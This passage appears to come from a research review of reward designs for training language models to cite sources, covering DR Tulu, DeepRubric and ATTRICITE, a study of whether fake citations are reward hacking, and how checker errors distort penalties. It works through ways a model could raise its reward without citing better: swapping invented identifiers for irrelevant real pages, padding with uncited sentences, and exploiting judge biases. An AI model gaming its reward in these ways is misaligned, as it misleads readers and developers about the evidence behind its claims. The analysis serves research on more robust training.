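The judge will sometimes be wrong. In Verma's tests on legal citations, models often accepted pages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the claim. A judge that made the same mistake would give such a page an F1 of 0.67 or 1.

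Joining the snippets also hides some bad citations. If one snippet supports a claim and two others are irrelevant, the joined text still supports the claim, and F1 is still 1. The reward therefore doesn't discourage a model from adding irrelevant citations to a claim it has already supported, although an auditor measuring citation precision would count them as failures.

### A five-claim answer

Suppose an answer makes five claims about drug X and related topics, each citing a different snippet. The table is based on the assumptions that the judge rates the distortion as partial support and that a claim whose only identifier matches nothing gets an F1 of 0. Shao and colleagues don't specify the score for that last case, but the judge would have no text to check for support.

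| Claim's citation | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Distortion, judged as partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifier that doesn't resolve | – | – | 0 |

The mean F1 is (1 + 0.667 + 0.667 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.467. Four of the five identifiers resolve, so the resolving share is 0.8. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.467 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60.

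The next table shows how the reward changes if the model changes one thing.

| Change to the answer | New reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the distortion so that the source fully supports the claim | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Replace the invented identifier with a real but irrelevant snippet | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Delete the invented identifier and leave the claim uncited | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Replace the irrelevant snippet with one that fully supports the claim | 0.72 | +0.12 |
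| Delete the invented identifier and its claim | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Replace the invented identifier with a snippet that fully supports the claim | 0.80 | +0.20 |

Replacing an invented source with an irrelevant one earns twice as much as correcting the distortion, although the claim still has no evidence behind it. A reader who follows the new citation will find a real page, but it won't help them check the claim. Finding a source that supports the claim earns far more than either change, so the reward does favor good evidence. But such a source is much harder to find, and a model that fails to find one can still earn the 0.08 by citing an irrelevant page.

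Longer answers can widen the gap. Correcting a distortion that the judge rated as partial support adds 0.2 divided by the number of claims. Replacing an invented identifier with an irrelevant snippet adds 0.4 divided by the number of distinct identifiers. If an answer makes 20 claims but cites 10 distinct identifiers, correcting the distortion adds 0.01 and replacing the invented identifier adds 0.04.

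A model could also raise its score by adding linking sentences, without changing its citations. If the program extracts these sentences as claims, each one that needs no citation gets an F1 of 1. Adding five of them to the example would raise the mean F1 to 0.73 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.76. Other parts of the training may discourage this padding, since the citation reward is only one of several.

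### DeepRubric's version

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted the reward for another 8-billion-parameter model. They kept the F1 for each claim and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but replaced the plain resolving share with a score for how the answer uses citations:

citation-use score = resolving share × share of cited claims that aren't trivially short × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

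Spread ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when citations are distributed more evenly through the answer. Count is the number of distinct identifiers that resolve, divided by six and capped at 1. The length condition presumably stops a model from attaching citations to fragments of a few characters.

The five-claim answer scores between 0.55 and 0.58 under this version, depending on the spread. Replacing the invented identifier with an irrelevant snippet adds 0.08 to 0.09 if the spread stays the same, and correcting the distortion still adds 0.04.

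The count gives models a reason to cite more. If every identifier resolves, going from one distinct citation to six raises the citation reward by 0.067. The extra snippets don't have to support anything. The judge reads a claim's snippets together, so a model could attach the extra ones to a well-supported claim without lowering its F1.

Zhu and colleagues also print their instructions to the judge, which are lenient about distortion. They told the judge to answer "partially supported" when more than half of a claim has support but "a small portion is not mentioned or contradicts the snippet", so the label covers both partial support and some distortions. For "fully supported", they required only that the source back most of the information in the claim, although they added that the claim and the source should be almost identical.

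Suppose a model writes that drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg over 12 weeks in adults, omitting that the trial included only adults under 60. The judge could reasonably call this full support because most of the information matches, and correcting the omission would then add nothing to the reward. The score for a reversed result is harder to predict. If the model writes that the drug *raises* pressure by 5 mmHg over 12 weeks in adults under 60, only one word contradicts the trial. A sensible judge would answer "no support" because the main point is wrong, but a judge that followed the instructions literally might count the matching details and give partial credit.

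Citation quality also makes up only 20% of the overall reward, with 50% for the rubric (a checklist of what the report should contain), 20% for format and 10% for searching. Correcting the distortion in the example therefore adds 0.008 to the overall reward. A training question has seven checklist items on average, so fully meeting one more adds about 0.07 if they have equal weights. The format score also adds 0.04 to the overall reward if the answer contains any citations.

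The checklist can catch some distortions that the citation score doesn't penalise, because the judge can compare the report with the passages supporting each factual item. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports, changed three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and negations, and had the judge score both versions. The original scored higher in 93.9% of pairs when the checklists were built from retrieved evidence before anyone had written the question, and in 86.8% when a model had written them after seeing the question and searching for it. Each altered report contained several errors, so a single dropped qualifier would probably be harder to catch. A checklist also can't penalise distortions of facts that its items don't mention.

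### What the training gained

Both models got much better at citing on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. The "before" column shows each model's scores after it learned to imitate example answers but before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Citation precision | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| DR Tulu | Citation recall | 51.6% | 71.6% |
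| DeepRubric | Citation precision | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| DeepRubric | Citation recall | 61.4% | 72.2% |

By comparison, OpenAI's Deep Research had 77.4% precision and 43.1% recall. A system built on Claude Sonnet that always follows the same fixed steps did better than either trained model, with 92.4% precision and 81.2% recall.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of their main run. They also continued training from step 650 both with and without it, and compared the two models at step 1,300. The model that dropped the reward scored 86.7 on SQAv2, and the one that kept it scored 86.4. Precision and recall make up half of that score, so citation quality can't have fallen far unless the other half improved enough to offset it.

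This suggests that the citation reward isn't needed late in training, but the test didn't cover the first 650 steps, when the model may have learned most of its citation habits. There are also slight signs that recall declined later. Zhu and colleagues list DR Tulu's recall as 76.1% at step 1,000 and 73.7% at step 1,900, and the finished model's was 71.6%, though differences this small could be chance. Zhu and colleagues ran no comparable test of their own citation reward.

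Judge models assign these scores, and a model can learn to score higher without citing any better. When Gao and colleagues used automatically measured recall to choose between answers, that measure rose about twice as much as recall measured by people. DR Tulu's training and its SQAv2 evaluation used different judges, which reduces this risk, but the risk remains if both judges make the same mistakes.

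Shao and colleagues also mention that a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, much as copied sentences gave Bing Chat high precision in 2023. Their system looks for such tricks during training. A language model compares the answers to each question, writes new checklist items that penalise bad patterns, and keeps the items that best separate good answers from bad ones.

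Neither paper breaks down the remaining errors by grade. Recall of about 72% means that the model still misses more than a quarter of the credit for supporting its claims, but the figure doesn't show whether the model left those claims uncited, cited sources that don't address them or distorted what the sources said.

### A reward for finding the right paper

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler reward. Its 4-billion-parameter model receives a passage from a published paper with one citation removed, searches the Semantic Scholar database and picks a paper to fill the gap. It can take at most five actions, such as searching, reading a paper or making its choice. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the original citation and 0 otherwise.

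The model can choose only a paper that one of its searches has returned, so it can't fabricate a source. It can't corrupt a reference because the title and authors come from the database, and it can't distort anything because the author has already written the claim. The remaining errors all earn a reward of 0. They are choosing an irrelevant paper, choosing a related paper that doesn't support the claim, and crediting the wrong one of several similar papers.

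Training on 350 passages raised the share of correct choices from 49.4% to 59.8%, averaged over three runs on 299 new passages. On biomedical passages, which weren't in the training data, the share rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The right paper turned up in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and when it did, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model without this training, did better, at 72.0%.

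One test passage cites AdaFuse, a method for estimating body positions from several camera views. Both the trained and untrained models found the right paper, but the untrained one chose a paper about recognising actions in video, whose method is also called AdaFuse. Another passage cites FlashAttention-2, and both models chose the original FlashAttention paper instead. The reward scores these two mistakes the same, although a reader would learn much more from the FlashAttention paper than from the one on recognising actions.

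The reward also measures whether a model cites the same paper as the author, which isn't quite the same as whether the paper supports the claim. Reviewers checked 100 passages and found that the author's own citation directly supported the claim in 68. In 20 others it only gave background, and in the rest it gave partial support, was loosely related or was unclear. For 15 of the 100, the reviewers could think of another paper that would have been reasonable to cite. The reward gives a model no credit for choosing such a paper, but full credit for copying an author's poor citation.

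Choi and colleagues also tried partial credit, in one version giving the model an extra 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in its search results, whether or not it chose that paper. With 350 training passages, the model trained this way chose correctly 52.0% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the all-or-nothing reward. With 1,000 passages, the two did about equally well. They tried only one size of bonus, so this is weak evidence against partial credit in general, but it shows that a bonus for a sensible intermediate step can make the final result worse.

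### Whether fake citations are reward hacking

All the citation rewards described above check that a cited source exists among the search results. Much of the training for ordinary chatbots instead rewards answers that people or other models prefer, and a judge who doesn't look up the references may prefer an answer with invented ones. A model that learned to invent references this way would be reward hacking, scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

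Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in 12 open models without search tools. The models came from three families, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. Naboulsi wrote down the predictions and methods before questioning any model.

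The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works and a third about real but little-cited ones. The remaining third had no correct work to cite. Each model answered every question four times, each time with different instructions.

#### What happens when users ask for citations

The clearest result came from comparing a plain question with one that also asked for at least two citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

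| Models | Plain question | Question asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations could increase fabrication just by making answers longer. To check this, Naboulsi also asked for answers of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points less than when asked for them. So length explains only a small part of the increase.

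Base models seldom cite anything, so their low rates don't mean that they are more careful. Only 5% of the answers from the OLMo-2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final post-trained version. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which fabricated more when asked for citations, much as the post-trained models did. With the larger set, the rise in fabrication among post-trained models remained, but the fall among base models almost disappeared.

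The size of the effect also depends on how reliably Naboulsi's system identified fabrications. It combined database searches with a judge model that could search the web. In a check of 150 citations against Naboulsi's own labels, it caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The original plan was to accept any citation the databases confirmed, which turned out to be a mistake. Under that plan, the gap between the changes in base and post-trained models is still large, at 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

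#### A judge that only counts

Naboulsi next tested what a careless judge would reward, using a simple preference model given four surface features of each answer: the number of citations, whether their format looked right, whether the author names looked plausible, and whether the journals looked plausible. The preference model had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final post-trained model's answers to the base model's 86% of the time.

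This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, it fell to 52%, because the preference model scored 856 of them as ties. In the other 48 pairs, the model scored the post-trained answer higher 38 times, so other features may matter a little, but they seldom decided the result. Naboulsi added this comparison after seeing that the planned one still compared answers with one citation against answers with none.

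The result shows that a reward for citing more would favour post-trained models, but not that any developer used such a reward. A judge that counted citations would give the five-claim answer full marks, even though only one of its citations is sound.

#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because training rewards it, post-training would increase fabrication most for real but little-cited works. A model is unlikely to remember these works, so the incentive to invent a reference is especially strong. Fabrication on questions about them did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. But it rose about as fast for well-known works, and the small difference could be due to chance. With 15 models, fabrication rose slightly faster for well-known works.

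The timing of the rise is another problem for the reward-hacking explanation. Most of the rise had appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers and there is no reward to hack. The odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were 10 times those of base models after that stage. They were 17 times those of base models after the next stage, which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and stayed there after the last. The example answers may have taught the models that a good answer has citations, without giving them the knowledge to supply real ones.

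Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that this is unproven. Models may invent references simply because users ask for them and training has taught models to do what users ask. The study also provides no evidence about the later grades, since none of its citations received the label for real works that don't support their claims.

Settling the question would take an experiment that varies the training reward, such as training two copies of the same model, one with a reward that checks whether cited works exist and one without. Shao and colleagues did something similar by switching off DR Tulu's citation reward in one of two otherwise identical runs. But they reported only overall scores, and their model cites from search results instead of from memory, so the comparison can't show whether the reward changed how often the model invented sources.

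## How much each kind of error should count in training

Published reward formulas give little weight to distortion. Under DR Tulu's formula, a model earns more reward by replacing an invented identifier with an irrelevant page than by correcting a misreported finding. A developer who wants different behaviour could bar fabrication and grade everything else, penalise all unsupported claims equally, penalise most the errors that readers miss, or reward the model for admitting that it found no source. Most of the evidence on these options comes from training on factual questions or mathematics, because few researchers have compared penalties for citation errors.

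### Barring fabrication and grading the rest

A developer can give no reward to any answer that cites a fabricated source, and have a judge model grade the remaining answers on whether their sources support their claims. Software can usually determine whether a source exists, so the first step depends little on a judge model. Ansari argues that conferences should run such existence checks on every submission, but doesn't discuss training.

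Gates have worked in other kinds of training. *H²R* (2026) rewards a model for its intermediate steps on mathematics problems only if the final answer is right. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. The share of wrong answers that scored highly for their steps was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and zero with the hard one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, also found that a gate stopped reward hacking. It recommends rewarding good habits only when the model achieves "the outcome you actually care about". For citations, that outcome is a source that supports the claim. A gate that checks only whether the source exists tests the easiest part of this, and a model can pass it by citing any real page.

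*What Broke & Why* also warns that a model learns nothing from a gate that almost no answer passes. Suppose a model fabricates 30% of its citations and puts ten in each answer. If the errors are independent, only 2.8% of answers pass (0.7¹⁰). If training compares eight answers to the same question, all eight will score zero about 80% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from the comparison. Withholding credit from only the fabricated citation, instead of the whole answer, avoids most of this problem.

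### Penalising all errors equally

The best evidence for equal penalties comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They gave an answer a reward of 1 if a judge model found no conflict between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so one wrong date was penalized as much as ten invented facts. They compared this reward with VeriScore, a graded reward based on the share of claims that the pages support. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The last column is a judge model's rating of general answer quality.

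| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model trained on the graded reward learned to add true but irrelevant facts and vague statements that were trivially true. Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding such statements to a response that contains an error does not raise its score.

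The two rewards also differ in what they count as an error, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of grading. A closer comparison used the same judge to rate answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles the judge preferred.

The all-or-nothing reward would need changes before it could score citations. It penalises only contradictions, so it would miss claims that none of the pages mention, which seem to be among the most common failures in AI-written text. Even with that corrected, it would penalise a slightly wrong figure as heavily as a reversed result, so training would not steer a model that can't avoid every error towards the less serious one.

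### Penalising what readers miss

If readers rarely notice a dropped qualifier, training may be the last chance to prevent it. Nobody seems to have argued in print that training should penalize errors more heavily when readers are less likely to notice them. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) comes closest. It examines software that asks a model the same question several times and flags answers that vary. Such software tends to miss "ghost" hallucinations, the wrong answers that a model repeats. The paper recommends evaluating these separately because a good average score can hide them. It studies detection by software rather than by readers, and it doesn't propose a training penalty.

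An error can be hard to spot and still do little harm. Few readers would have noticed that the writer turned 42 abscesses into 42 patients, but the change misled them very little. The judge model may also miss errors that readers miss, and a heavy penalty has no effect on an error the judge doesn't catch.

### Rewarding an admission that no source was found

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing. If a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing useful.

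DR Tulu's reward has the same weakness. If a claim needs a citation, leaving it uncited and citing an irrelevant page both give an F1 of 0, but the judge might mistakenly accept the irrelevant page as support.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect:

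expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to decline to answer questions. Their reward treated "I don't know" as no worse than a right answer. After training, the model declined 55.2% of questions in one test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It could have earned the maximum reward by declining every question, but the training also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

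*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) objects that a model can't report an error it doesn't internally represent, and that models make some errors with high confidence. This objection is strongest for references written from memory. A model with search can compare the claim with the page, though Verma's tests show that models often misjudge that comparison.

A model can also answer "no source found" without searching properly. A developer could give credit for that answer only if the search log shows a reasonable attempt and none of the retrieved pages supports the claim.

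### Harm times the chance of escape

These options can be combined by asking how much harm an error is likely to do after the answer reaches a reader. The rule below is an original proposal that nobody has tested in training:

penalty for one error = harm if nobody notices × chance that nobody notices

The table applies it to the drug X example, using invented harm scores from 0 to 10. The chances of escape come from the invented detection rates used earlier for readers who check 10% or 50% of citations.

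| Error | Harm | Escapes when readers check 10% | Penalty | Escapes when readers check 50% | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source for a true finding | 2 | 90.5% | 1.8 | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| Silent source for a claim about headaches | 4 | 96% | 3.8 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Dropped age limit | 6 | 98% | 5.9 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Fabricated source for a dangerous dose | 9 | 90.5% | 8.1 | 52.5% | 4.7 |

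Casual readers miss nearly every error, so the penalty depends almost entirely on harm. The chance that an error goes unnoticed matters more when readers check often, or when software checks citations before anyone sees them. If a product automatically removes citations that fail an existence check, few fabrications will reach readers, so the rule gives them a low penalty.

A developer should estimate the chance that a citation error goes unnoticed from what readers do, because people overstate how often they check. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations. In Ding's chatbot experiment, participants inspected citations in about 10% of the answers that included them.

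The simple rule leaves out the cost of errors that readers do notice. Someone who discovers that a paper doesn't exist has still wasted time looking for it. A fuller version is:

penalty = harm if missed × chance of escape + cost if noticed × (1 − chance of escape)

If noticing the first fabrication in the table costs the reader 1 point, its penalty for careful readers rises from 1.1 to 1.5.

Harm is the hardest part to estimate. Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their objection is weaker for a specialised product. The developer of a medical assistant knows roughly who will use it, and could have a judge sort claims into low, medium and high stakes. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't know this about its users. Sorting claims also adds a step where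 the judge can make mistakes.

The rule leaves out how often an error occurs because training already accounts for frequency. Suppose a model makes 90 silent-source errors and 10 fabrications in every 1,000 citations, and each error is penalized 1 point. Silent-source errors then account for 90 penalty points and fabrications for 10, a ratio of nine to one. If the developer also made each penalty proportional to the error's frequency, the ratio would be 81 to one, and training would do almost nothing to reduce fabrication.

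Very rare errors may still need more training questions that tend to provoke them. Adding these questions would help more than increasing the penalty, because a model can't learn from a penalty it never receives.

### Harm from misreported sources

The best-known case of harm from a misreported source began with a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, which reported a low rate of addiction among hospital patients. Becker notes in a *BMJ* editorial that it covered 39,946 inpatients, about a third of whom had received opioids. The letter contained no evidence about people taking opioids at home for chronic pain.

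In 2017, the same journal published an analysis by Leung and colleagues of the 608 articles that had cited the letter. Other letters the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that opioids were safe, according to Inverse. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quotes one article's statement that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

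Most of these citations count as distortions on the scale, because they extend a finding about short hospital treatment to other patients. An existence check would have passed all of them, and a judge model might have passed many. Zhu and colleagues told their judge to call a claim fully supported if the source backs most of its information, and the letter does report that addiction was rare.

Leung and colleagues believe the citations "contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by easing doctors' worries about addiction, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. A count of citations can't show how many prescriptions they caused. Citations rose after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1995, so some of the articles may have resulted from enthusiasm for opioids as well as adding to it. But the case does show that medical papers can keep leaving out a qualifier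 for decades on a question where mistakes kill people.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how such errors spread among 242 papers on the belief that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. One paper, a study of five patients, found neither the protein nor its precursor in three of them, and found them in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief.

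Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths, chains of papers citing one another in support of the belief. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers, so it exaggerates the effect on people's opinions. Still, a reader who met the claim late in a chain would have had to trace it back through several papers to find the mistake.

The belief also gained support from citations to papers that did not address the claim being made. Greenberg found 37 citations for the narrower claim that the protein builds up before other signs of the disease. Nine of them led to papers that did not address the timing. Other papers presented the idea as fact but cited papers that had offered it only as a hypothesis.

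No penalty on individual citations would have corrected the whole problem, because an author can report every cited paper accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out others. Four papers with supportive data received 94% of the 214 citations to the original experiments, while six with weaker or contrary data received 6%.

Errors like these spread because authors copy citations without reading the source. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes this as a cascade. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 estimate that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists. That estimate comes from tracking repeated misprints, so it is indirect evidence of whether authors read their sources.

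### Harms particular to fabrication

Fabricated sources waste the time of people who try to find them. Ansari and *GhostCite* both raise this problem, but neither measures the time lost. *GhostCite* adds that future models may repeat invented references if they learn from papers that contain them. It also warns that researchers may stop trusting references in general, which would make every paper slower to review.

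A reader can at least correct a distorted citation by reading the source. Anyone who opened the 1980 letter could see that the patients were in hospital. With a fabricated source there is nothing to read, and a reader who fails to find it may not know whether the claim is false or just badly referenced.

Fabrication also distributes credit wrongly. Denny and colleagues found a reference that gave the title of a real computing-education paper but named four people who hadn't written it. On the scale this is a corrupted reference, since the title still identifies the paper, but the real authors lose a citation. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are less likely to match a real author's profile. Those that do match tend to credit authors who are already productive and highly cited, and disproportionately those with male names.

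These harms are a good reason to penalise every fabrication, even when the claim it supports is true, but they don't show that a fabrication always deserves a larger penalty than a distortion. The documented harm from distortion is much worse, though distortions have had far longer to do damage and fabricated references were rare before 2024.

### What checker errors do to a penalty

A penalty works only as well as the checker that applies it. A developer might deduct 1 point for citing a page that doesn't contain the claim, but a checker can miss that error or penalize a sound citation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of wrong page numbers in court opinions and flagged 13.1% of sound citations.

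With those rates, a stated penalty of 1 would deduct an average of 0.598 points per error. The developer would have to set the penalty at 1 ÷ 0.598 = 1.67 to make the average 1. Each sound citation would then lose an average of 0.131 × 1.67 = 0.22 points because of false alarms. If 10 citations in 100 were wrong, the wrong citations would lose 10 points in total and the sound ones 19.7, so about two-thirds of the punishment would fall on sound citations.

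Training can still work, because the model learns from the difference between sound and failed citations, which is 0.78 here. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain that the strength of this signal depends on the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.598 − 0.131 = 0.467. A difference of one full point would require a penalty of 1 ÷ 0.467 = 2.14.

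When a checker catches obvious errors more often than subtle ones, errors with the same stated penalty also end up with different average penalties. The same model caught 99.8% of citations to unrelated cases, so a stated penalty of 1 would average almost 1 for those but only 0.6 for a wrong page. Setting a separate penalty for each kind of error would correct this only if the checker could identify which kind it had found, and Verma's checkers answered only yes or no.

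Checker errors also interfere with Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Suppose a model earns 1 point when the checker accepts a citation, loses the penalty when the checker flags it, and gets 0 for saying it found no source. The table shows how confident the model would need to be for citing to be worthwhile.

| Penalty | Confidence needed with a perfect checker | Confidence needed with GPT-5.4's error rates |
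|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | Citing is never worthwhile |

At the lowest penalty, the checker accepts so many bad citations that the model scores better on average by citing even when it is probably wrong. At the highest penalty, false alarms deduct so many points that even a citation certain to be sound loses 0.31 points on average. The 75% threshold stays almost the same, but only because the two kinds of checker error happen to cancel out.

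A more cautious checker isn't clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of sound citations. Each flag would need to carry a penalty of 2.74 to average 1 per error, and sound citations would then lose only 0.11 on average. But the model being trained would receive large penalties rarely and unpredictably, which makes the training signal noisier. Gupta and Joshi also describe coding experiments in which accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones when the signal was equally strong.

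All these figures are based on the assumption that the checker errs at random. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Verma's checkers tended to accept wrong pages that shared a topic with the claim, a pattern a model could learn to exploit. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the model is never penalized for an error that the checker always accepts.

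A developer would also need to keep measuring the checker during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, run outside training, in which the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A penalty calculated from the 68% rate would be far too low once the rate had fallen to 17%.

### Half credit and narrower claims

A citation arguably deserves some credit when its source supports part of the claim. Shao and colleagues score partial support as 0.5, which gives a model something to learn from when full support is rare. But Zhu and colleagues' "partially supported" label also covers claims that the source partly contradicts.

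The judge could split a claim and score each part separately. Suppose an answer states that drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg and prevents strokes, and cites the trial by Okafor and Lind. If the trial supports the first half but doesn't address strokes, the judge could score the halves 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. If the trial contradicts the second half, the judge could give that half a negative score.

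The model can improve its score by finding a source on strokes or by narrowing the claim to blood pressure. Narrowing is often the right choice. Training Chen and colleagues' model mostly removed false claims from the biographies it wrote. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

A model can also narrow its claims too much. "Drug X may affect blood pressure" is fully supported but almost useless. When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers. A reward for citations therefore needs a separate reward for covering what the user asked, such as the checklist Zhu and colleagues use.

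If the user asked about strokes, the most useful answer would report the effect on blood pressure and add that the trial didn't measure strokes. Neither DR Tulu's citation reward nor DeepRubric's specifically rewards that addition, although a checklist item could. An answer that includes it should earn more than one that doesn't mention strokes, because the reader learns that the question is still open.

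### Whether errors move into subtler grades

A reward that penalises only detectable errors could train a model to make subtler ones. A model that is penalised for inventing papers might learn to find better evidence, or it might learn to cite real papers that don't address its claims.

Developers could easily mistake ordinary progress for this kind of displacement. Suppose a model produces 100 fabricated and 300 silent sources in every 1,000 citations, and training eliminates the fabrications. If 300 silent sources remain, training fixed one problem without affecting the other. If there are now 400, the model has replaced the fabrications with silent sources. Silent sources make up all the remaining errors in both cases, so developers can only tell the two apart by counting them.

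Some evidence suggests that easily checked errors disappear first. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained models to write peer reviews and replies to them, with a reward for matching the citations in the text to the reference list. The review model's score on this reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 within 100 training steps and then levelled off. The paper describes a much slower improvement in factual grounding up to step 800. This difference in speed doesn't show that the reward made any error more common.

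*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. A weak check that only tested whether the number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributions. The researchers didn't train the agents on such a check, so training on one can't have caused these errors.

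The most direct evidence comes from tasks other than citation, where models have repeatedly learned to satisfy a checker without doing what its designers wanted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that answered in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judge models, and models in training learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A judge that accepts a source as support because it covers the same topic as the claim has a similar kind of bias.

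Training a model to avoid easy errors might also reduce the hard ones. A model that learns to search before citing will have more real evidence to work with, and DR Tulu's citation precision and recall both improved during training. But its reward depended on whether sources supported the claims as well as whether they existed, so the improvement is weak evidence that a reward for existence alone would have the same effect.

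No published experiment seems to isolate displacement in citations. Naboulsi calls for experiments that change the reward during training, which would be the right approach here too. Researchers could train three copies of one model, the first with no citation reward, the second with a reward for citing sources that exist, and the third with a reward for citing sources that exist and support the claim. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would read the sources and count the errors of each grade per 1,000 claims, along with the uncited claims. If the second copy produced more silent sources or distortions than the first, that would be good evidence that the existence check had shifted errors to kinds it can't detect.
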